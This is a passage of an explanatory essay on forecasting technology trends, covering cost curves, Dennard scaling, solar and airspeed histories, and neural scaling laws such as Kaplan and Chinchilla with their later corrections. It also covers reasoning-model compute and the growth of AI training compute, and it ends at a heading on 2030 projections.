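A forecaster can use these results to attach probabilities to a new forecast. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a median price of about $0.15 for 2030, with a range of about $0.05 to $0.42 within one standard deviation. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

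These odds depend on the new technology being similar enough to the 53 old ones, the same kind of judgment Knight's insurer makes about buildings. The method uses no information about causes, so it can't predict a physical limit or a change in the law. It also needs a unit that keeps its meaning over time, such as a kilowatt-hour. A television set is a poor unit because one from 1950 is a different product from one made in 1970. Compute is much easier to measure in a stable unit than AI capability is. The scores apply to costs, and Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more often.

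### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and other laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was almost as accurate.

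The results were close because production usually grew exponentially too. Wright's law has the form

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *x* is cumulative production and *B* and *w* are constants. If production grows as *e*^(*gt*), cost falls as *e*^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later study, found that when one law gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount.

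If production stops growing, progress continues at the same rate under Moore's law but slows under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues had few examples of falling production, so their data can't settle which law is right in that case. Any forecast of AI progress after spending levels off has to assume one or the other.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula that combined time and production. It fitted the past well, but they dropped it from the comparison because its forecasts were too erratic.

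### Transistor counts and clock speeds

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion. That is an average of one doubling every two years for 53 years, which matches Moore's revised forecast.

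Chipmakers helped the forecast come true by planning their investments around a shared industry roadmap that assumed Moore's law would continue. Part of the recent growth also comes from using more silicon, since Blackwell joins two pieces together. According to *Dennard scaling*, a set of course notes on computer hardware, transistor density has grown more slowly since about 2006. But transistors are still shrinking, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* reports that Samsung, TSMC and Intel all plan further reductions.

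Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose alongside transistor counts for decades and then stopped. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why the two could rise together. Lecture slides from UMSL, the University of Missouri–St. Louis, give the formula for a chip's power use:

power = *α* × *C* × *F* × *V*²

Here *α* is the share of time spent switching, *C* is capacitance (the charge stored per volt), *F* is the clock frequency and *V* is the voltage. If engineers halve the width of a transistor, its capacitance and voltage also halve, and it can switch twice as fast. Its power use, which is proportional to *CFV*², is therefore multiplied by ½ × 2 × ¼, or a quarter. Four such transistors fit where one did before, so the chip runs twice as fast without getting hotter.

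This worked only while voltage could keep falling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits. Engineers found it hard to reduce the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. According to the course notes, the first signs of trouble appeared in a Pentium 4 processor from 2004. Practical clock speeds have been around 4 GHz (billion cycles a second) since 2006, according to the UMSL slides.

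The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 0.74 MHz (million cycles a second) in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Another twenty years at that rate would have taken it past 600 GHz, more than a hundred times the speed actually reached. A forecaster who had only the 33 years of clock speeds had little reason to expect the slowdown, but an engineer who knew that the gains depended on lowering the voltage could see that it couldn't fall forever.

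Chipmakers used their extra transistors to put more processors on each chip and run them in parallel, which happens to suit AI training well. A 2004 forecast of calculations per chip would have been much more accurate than a forecast of clock speed, because engineers could raise calculations per chip by adding processors.

### Solar power and the official outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for each source of energy in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about S-curves, recounts how these scenarios repeatedly showed new solar installations levelling off soon, while actual installations kept growing. The IEA presents the scenarios as the result of particular policies, not as predictions, but many readers use them as forecasts.

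Farmer and Lafond noticed at the time the gap between the IEA's scenarios and the growth trend. One of the IEA's more optimistic scenarios had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar energy had grown 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and extending that trend would have it supplying 20% of all the world's energy by 2027.

The trend was too optimistic. It implied that solar would supply about 4% to 6% of all energy by 2023. Solar panels produced 5.3% of electricity that year, which is roughly 2% of all energy if generating electricity still uses about 40% of the total, as it did when Farmer and Lafond wrote. The IEA scenario looks too pessimistic. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) gives a central projection of 12.3% of electricity in 2030 and 19.6% in 2040, so solar would pass 16% about fifteen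 years earlier than in the IEA scenario.

Jakhmola and colleagues also checked what different methods would have forecast for 2023 from data up to 2015.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Jakhmola and colleagues' model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

Over only eight years, the exponential curve gave more than double the actual solar share and the S-curve less than a third of it. Jakhmola and colleagues did better by studying countries separately. National growth often speeds up, steadies and then speeds up again when policy changes. Countries that adopted solar early also show what may happen in later adopters. But they built the model after 2023 and kept the version that performed best, so its success is less impressive than that of an equally accurate forecast published in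 2015 would have been.

The official outlooks went wrong partly because energy models typically calculate the cheapest way to meet demand under given policies and represent feedback poorly. Cheaper panels lead to more installations, which lower costs further and build political support for more.

### Aircraft speed records

Propeller aircraft raised the official air speed record to 469 mph by 1939. Jets raised it to 606 mph in 1945 and 822 mph in August 1955. On 10 March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, reached 1,132 mph, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. The record passed 2,000 mph in 1965. In July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane set a record of 2,193 mph, which no one has beaten in the fifty years since.

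*Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds that the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. A forecaster in 1955 who extended the earlier rate would have predicted about 980 mph for 1965, less than half the actual record. A forecaster in 1965 who extended the new rate would have predicted about 3,500 mph for 1976 and 10,000 mph for today. Within about twenty years, the same method gave one forecast that was far too low and another that was far too high.

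Each type of engine had its own limit, and the overall trend continued as long as someone developed a faster type. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend to a lack of economic and political will to develop the next type. Faster crewed flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, though it doesn't count towards the speed record because another aircraft carried it into the air. To predict when the trend would end, a forecaster would have needed to know how much governments and airlines would pay for speed.

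### How often progress jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the wider search for sudden leaps in technology that included the Fairey Delta 2. Grace's group measured each leap by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which the group counts as a 95-year discontinuity. The Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years early by this measure.

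AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first transatlantic telegraph, and nuclear weapons, which brought about seven thousand years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a leap in any year, or about 1.5% over fifteen years. The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain leaps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

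Some leaps were predictable to anyone watching the right trend. Aircraft were getting faster for years before 1919 but couldn't cross the Atlantic, so they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record. Once their range was long enough, the record jumped. Leaps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

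Lasting changes in the rate of progress were more common than leaps equal to a century of progress. Grace finds at least one fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a discontinuity, although she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For a forecast decades ahead, a new growth rate matters more than a single leap because its effect compounds.

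The study looked for progress that arrived early, so it doesn't measure how often progress stalls, but its histories include some long stalls. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years. British warships grew so fast that one curve fitted to their size reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of the late 1850s, was even larger than the warships, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

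### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

People who doubt AI forecasts often argue that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve (or sigmoid), which rises quickly and then flattens. A post on Astral Codex Ten agrees, since nothing can grow forever, but objects that this doesn't tell us when growth will slow. Its examples of forecasts that predicted a slowdown too soon include the solar outlooks, United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off, and an S-curve fitted to AI task lengths in early 2026.

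The mathematics explains why the timing is so hard to predict. A standard S-curve is

*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential *L* × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). If growth is 40% a year, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint two years later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 5% below the exponential, and ordinary noise can easily hide a difference that small. Jakhmola and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where the estimated ceiling often moved a lot as new years came in.

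A forecaster who knows what limits the growth can do better. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people are still able to catch a disease, and chip engineers knew about the voltage limit. For someone who knows nothing about the cause, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which treats a trend as likely to last about as long again as it has lasted. In the post's version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. By this formula, if AI's current trend began in 2019, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

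By the same formula, the trend has a 26% chance of lasting another twenty years. Counting from 2010, when the faster growth of training compute began, raises that to 44%. So Lindy's law is a good reply to someone sure that progress is about to stop, but gives little support to a forecast for 2046. For a trend that has lasted fifteen years, the law gives almost the same odds as the forecaster who initially treated every yearly probability of a break as equally likely, and it depends just as much on that starting assumption.

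### Trends that never enter the data

All these success rates come from technologies that left a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, and a product that nobody buys rarely lasts that long. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies. A list of technologies that looked promising at the time would contain many more failures than a database of long cost histories.

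Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, dropping 13 of their initial 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. American experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power for decades, typically by a factor of about three, so forecasters at the time would not always have known to exclude these technologies.

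About three-quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical histories end around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The 1973 oil shock sharply raised the price of the raw material for many of these chemicals, so the test leaves out a period when their trends were especially likely to break.

People extrapolate AI's trends because they have been unusually steep, and part of any unusually steep record is likely to be luck. Forecasters should therefore expect somewhat slower growth than a fitted line suggests, even if they know of no limit ahead.

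## Neural scaling laws: what they predict and what they do not

AI developers can partly test a scaling trend by experiment, which nobody can do with a historical trend such as the one for solar panels. They train many small models, vary the inputs, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a model that will cost thousands of times as much to train. Because the curve relates loss to compute, data or model size rather than to time, a forecaster can use it to estimate what loss to expect from a given amount of compute, but not when anyone will have that compute.

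### How researchers fit the curve

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −log *p* over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but real text isn't that predictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss.

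Training a model with *N* parameters (its adjustable numbers) on *D* tokens takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

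*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C*₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and changes to the model's shape, such as making it deeper and narrower, had little effect. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit this simple form get an exponent of about 0.05.

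Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their law would fail. Their recipe for spending a growing compute budget added data slowly, so the law eventually predicted a lower loss than a model could reach with so little data. They put that point at around 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ operations) and a loss of about 1.7, though they thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. Extending the line to a hundred times that much compute gives a loss of 1.33, which may be lower than the unpredictability of language allows. Researchers now usually add a constant to the formula to represent this floor.

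### A straight line with the wrong slope

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They found that the best model size grew with compute as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

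Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data. All three gave exponents close to 0.5 for both, so model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases.

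Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this at scale. Their employer, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Their fitted curves implied that, for the same compute, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as much text would perform better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied text collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. In one of their three methods, the largest compute budget used to fit the curve was 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the prediction held at about 190 times that budget. But they had only this one pair of large models to compare.

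The error in the 2020 advice grew with compute because the advice had the wrong exponent for model size. At 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's recipe gave a model about 1.6 times as large as Chinchilla's recipe did. If the two exponents stay fixed at 0.73 and 0.50, the ratio grows to about 7 at Gopher's compute budget.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the mistake by repeating Kaplan's procedure and changing one thing at a time. The figure to compare with the first row is 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues had before they adjusted their results for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates).

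| Procedure | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's original set-up, repeated | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each token. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same long warm-up, an early stretch of training in which developers gradually increase the size of each adjustment. Small models therefore had to use extra text to get through it. Both choices distorted the results for the small models and changed the slope of the line.

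Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a similar cause using a different method. They started from Chinchilla's formula, left out the parameters that Kaplan had left out (those that store the vocabulary), and considered only models of the sizes Kaplan had used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. In a model with about 20 million parameters, the omitted parameters are around half the total. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, but both later studies found that the schedule made little difference.

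None of this was visible in the quality of the fit. Porian's uncorrected line had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the corrected line's 0.997. Anyone who judged the 2020 law by how closely its points lay on a line would have trusted it, and so would anyone who repeated the experiment with the same conventions.

The Chinchilla result has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that it holds under a range of deliberate changes to the original analysis. But its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that expects millions of users may do better with a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer then costs less to produce.

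Prediction is also harder for models that depart from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits laws to models that all share one ratio and uses them to predict models with other ratios. In this test, Chinchilla's formula has an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's has an average of 0.50.

### Working the Chinchilla formula

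Hoffmann and colleagues' third method produced a formula for loss itself:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. For Chinchilla, with *N* at 70 billion and *D* at 1.4 trillion, the terms are 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making *N* and *D* each ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and gives 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, or about 1.81.

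These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, suspected a problem because the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

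*L* = 1.82 + 482.0 / *N*^0.348 + 2085.4 / *D*^0.366

They found two causes. The program that searched for the best constants averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The table gives the loss under both formulas.

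| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two formulas describe the same training runs and predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the gap between their predictions more than triples by the last row of the table. The published formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.81. The corrected formula has a minimum loss slightly above 1.81, however much compute is used, although that minimum has a standard error of 0.03 and could be a little lower.

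The recommended amounts of training data differed even more. For a model with 1 billion parameters, Hoffmann's first method gave 20 billion tokens and the faulty third method gave 27 billion. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, they gave 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion. Once corrected, the third method is consistent with the other two, so Chinchilla's main conclusion still holds.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave reasons for caution about long extrapolations. Their curve for the best model size at each level of compute bent slightly at high compute, so the straight line may overstate how large the best models should be. They also trained on most text no more than once, so the formula describes training on fresh text. The third row of the table would need a hundred times as much fresh text as Chinchilla used.

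Even if the formula is exactly right, we can't tell from it whether a larger model can debug a program or find a mistake in a proof. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means only that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

Part of the reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that a new model raises its probability of getting those tokens right from 1% to 90%. The new model is far more useful to anyone who needs that reasoning, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. Kaplan and colleagues noted this problem in 2020 and compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies drive it.

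### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most impressive public test of a scaling law. OpenAI used the same methods to train a series of smaller models, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on internal code that was not in the training data and fitted a power law with a floor to the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss, without using any partial results. In the published graph, GPT-4's actual loss falls almost exactly on the curve.

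At 5x a year, frontier training compute would take nearly six years to grow by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI's prediction across that range was easier than a six-year forecast because OpenAI controlled the methods and the data, kept them consistent across the series, and had to wait only for one training run to finish. A forecaster looking six years ahead has to allow for other companies, new methods and different data. The success was also self-reported, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute.

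OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered a prediction for each group before GPT-4's training finished. The report shows the prediction for only one group, which was very close and was based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The other five predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest problems.

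This method works only when small models occasionally succeed, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one takes a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of tries. This excluded the problems that matter most for forecasting new abilities.

On another task, called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A simple extrapolation from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

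### From loss to tasks

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. They called these abilities emergent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, the benchmark gives credit only if every token is right, and mistakes are independent.

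| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model improves steadily down the left column, its benchmark score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who measures the quantity in the left column can see the improvement before the benchmark score rises.

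This explains many jumps well, but it solves only part of the forecaster's problem. A person who needs a working answer cares about the right-hand column. A small error in predicting the left column can also produce a much larger error in the right. A forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per token when the true figure is 95% will predict a score of 35% instead of 60%. Some jumps also remain whatever the metric. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the work since Schaeffer's reply, concludes that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

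*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often loss predicts task scores, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed the simple curve that such studies usually assume, which becomes a straight line after a transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use or showed no trend.

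The pattern for a single task could also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three behaved differently in the two sets of results. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. In another case, an apparent lack of trend came from testing models whose losses were too similar. The 39% figure therefore comes from one experimental set-up, and better experiments could raise it. Still, the tasks were standard and the original researchers had not been careless, so a forecaster who assumes without checking that a new task will scale smoothly is taking a large risk.

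Later research has clarified when loss predicts ability. According to one result reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in size and design. This is much more encouraging for a developer planning one large run with a fixed dataset than for someone forecasting 2035, because companies keep changing their data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which accuracy follows a simple power law in compute, but describes task-level prediction in general as much noisier than loss prediction. It also cites evidence that training models on the kind of task in a test can make their scores look more predictable while confounding the effects of compute and time.

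*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict future scores instead of using a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen before. Because the network predicts the later part of a model's accuracy record from the earlier part, it is useful to a developer midway through a training run. It is little help to a forecaster interested in a model whose training has not started, or in a task on which every score so far is at chance.

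### Reasoning models and new uses for compute

All the laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 it was reasonable to attribute a model's abilities mainly to this stage. GPT-4 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers guide further training, but OpenAI found that this made no significant difference to the model's exam results.

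That changed in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Developers train such models on problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics or programming, using reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. The models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes extra compute with each use. Developers could now raise scores by using more compute for either reinforcement learning or reasoning, without lowering the pretraining loss.

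This trend break was unusual because the old laws still held. Pretraining loss could keep following its curve while the relation between that loss and performance on mathematics or code shifted. A forecaster who had carefully mapped pretraining compute to test scores using models from 2020 to 2023 would have expected too little progress on those tasks. No one could have predicted this shift from Kaplan's or Hoffmann's data, since none of their models used compute in these ways.

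Researchers have begun to fit laws to reinforcement learning as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed, *R*₀ is the starting level, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which half the possible gain is reached, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, when results are unstable. It uses success rates on 1,000 problems held back from training but drawn from the same source. The curve therefore describes progress on problems like those in training, and a forecaster can't assume it holds for other kinds.

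Other researchers use a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, so that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this line with the S-curve and finds that both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99. The S-curve's plateau usually appears only at much higher compute than most researchers can afford, so they rarely have the data to tell which law is right.

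For example, an S-curve that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and has *B* equal to 1 gives a success rate of 40% at half the midpoint compute, 50% at the midpoint and 60% at twice the midpoint. These three points lie exactly on a straight line that rises by 10 percentage points with each doubling of compute.

| Compute (midpoint = 1) | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
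| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 68% | 70% |
| 16 | 76% | 90% |
| 64 | 79% | 110% |

At twice the compute in the data, the two forecasts are almost the same. At 32 times, one has nearly stopped rising and the other has passed 100%, which is impossible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that real extrapolations in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but that results varied more in coding and planning because training was noisier. Longer extrapolations may also work, but this test covered only a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's test.

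Public evidence about compute at run time is thinner. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed scores on a mathematics competition rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute spent on thinking. A simpler use of run-time compute, making many separate attempts, is easier to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

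1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 63%. If *p* is zero, extra attempts don't help. Even when *p* is above zero, they help only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A computer can check a program against its tests or a formal proof line by line, but it can't check a business plan as easily.

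Run-time compute also makes the scores that forecasters extrapolate harder to interpret. The same model can now score much higher when it runs for an hour than when it answers quickly. A graph of scores against training compute or release date may therefore rise partly because testers have allowed newer models to use more run-time compute on each question.

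## The growth of training compute and projections to 2030

Scaling laws don't include dates, so a forecaster who relies on them also has to predict how much compute developers will use in each future year. OpenAI published the best-known early estimate of the growth in training compute in 2018, and the largest training runs almost stopped growing soon afterwards.

### How the 2018 trend broke

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers prominent systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI estimated each system's compute from the model's design or the hardware used. For example, AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips (GPUs) for five or six days. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran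 at a third of their top speed, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Such estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet onward, as in the 2018 trend, the largest run of October 2026 would use about 5 × 10³² operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. The 2018 trend's figure for mid-2025 is about 40,000 times too high.

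The "AI and Compute" trend failed early. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, found that the compute used for the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

By 2022 researchers had a larger dataset, with 93 models from AlexNet onwards, which gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for training compute. The table separates the effect of choosing different models from the effect of adding later years.

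| Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Larger dataset, 2012–2017 (31 models) | 3.7 months | 9.5x |
| Larger dataset, 2017–2022 (62 models) | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| Larger dataset, 2012–2022 (93 models) | 5.7 months | 4.3x |

About a fifth of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from using a different set of models for the same years. The rest comes from including the years after 2017. A slowdown alone can't fully explain the difference, because the doubling time for the whole decade is longer than for either half. The line fitted to the first half ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line fitted to the second half starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹.

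A few enormous runs probably caused much of that drop. In January 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and that October AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master. Nobody trained a larger model until August 2021. These runs came at the end of OpenAI's data, where they most influenced the slope.

Excluding the largest models, training compute doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward, so growth did not slow. For the largest models alone, the doubling time rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, although the first figure is based on only seven models. The slowdown therefore looks real for the largest training runs, which OpenAI had set out to measure, but may not have happened for other models.

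OpenAI's history of the period suggests why such growth couldn't last. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 they were using up to a hundred. New methods then let them spread the work over many more. Much of the growth came from this move from a few GPUs to many, which a field can make only once. After that, further increases have to come from better chips, longer runs or bigger budgets.

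A forecaster in 2018 could have worked out roughly when the growth in training compute would become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If we start from $5 million and assume that compute per dollar grows by 1.3x a year, the largest run on OpenAI's trend would have required the world's entire hardware budget by about the end of 2023. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth would soon become unaffordable.

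OpenAI wrote that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would continue, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. It also added older data showing that compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012, so growth had already sped up once before it later slowed.

### What Epoch AI projects for 2030

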